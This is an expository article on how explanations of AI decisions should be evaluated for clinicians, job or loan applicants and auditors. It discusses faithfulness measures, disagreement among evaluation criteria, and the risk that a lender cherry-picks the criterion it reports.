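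**A clinician making a decision** needs to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In the seminar's example, a nurse must choose which patient gets the one free intensive care bed. The nurse chooses alone, then sees an AI's ranking, with or without an explanation, and chooses again. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its correct and incorrect rankings. Testing whether the nurse can predict the AI's rankings is optional. But the explanation must be faithful if the clinician uses it to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the AI for the wrong reasons.

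**An applicant contesting a decision** needs an accurate explanation of their own case, in terms they can act on. In the seminar's hiring example, the participants consider counterfactuals especially useful for job applicants, and feature attributions more useful for hiring managers and watchdogs looking for discrimination. High average accuracy is not enough for applicants. If a lender's explanations are accurate for 95% of refusals, one refused applicant in 20 still gets a false reason. If the explanation is a counterfactual, the lender could avoid this by running the model on the changed application before sending each letter.

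**An auditor** needs to know how a system behaves across many cases. The seminar's priorities are that the auditor actually understands the system and that the explanations are faithful, stable and cover as many cases as possible. These priorities also apply to language models, although none of the seminar's examples involves one. An auditor who suspects gender bias could run the concept test by Matton and colleagues on many questions. The auditor should report the result for the worst category as well as the average, because the average can hide failures like Gemma 3 12B's on the driving dilemmas.

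The participants also list the auditor's trust in the system as one of the most important measures. This seems wrong, because a good explanation of a biased system should reduce that trust. They are more convincing about the limits of explanations in an audit. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of its model cannot show that all the refusals were correct.

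### Legitimate variety or unfit measures?

Shanklin and colleagues consider the variety of criteria unsurprising. If a developer, an applicant and an auditor rely on different claims, they need different tests, and no single ranking of explanations could serve all of them.

Others see the disagreement as a sign that the measures are not ready. Shanklin and colleagues quote one study's conclusion that some faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another study questions whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for models that process networks of connected items. The Dagstuhl participants had similar complaints. Timo Speith's preliminary review of 160 publications found nearly 250 proposed properties, many overlapping or synonymous. Simone Stumpf objected that researchers describe and measure the same technical properties in different ways, which makes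 them hard to apply consistently.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree because they serve different purposes, but that does not explain why a single measure gave inconsistent rankings in the study by Tomsett and colleagues, or why the tests that Zaman and Srivastava tried often did no better than chance. Shanklin and colleagues accept that reliability is a separate matter and say they are addressing the earlier question of what a test should measure. A criterion must therefore test the claim that users will rely on, and do so reliably. Many current measures have not met the second requirement, however well they suit the purpose.

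A lender that can choose among non-equivalent criteria could abuse that freedom by trying several and reporting the one that favours its preferred explanation. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a test and the reasons for them. This would help most if the lender had to commit to those choices before seeing any scores.
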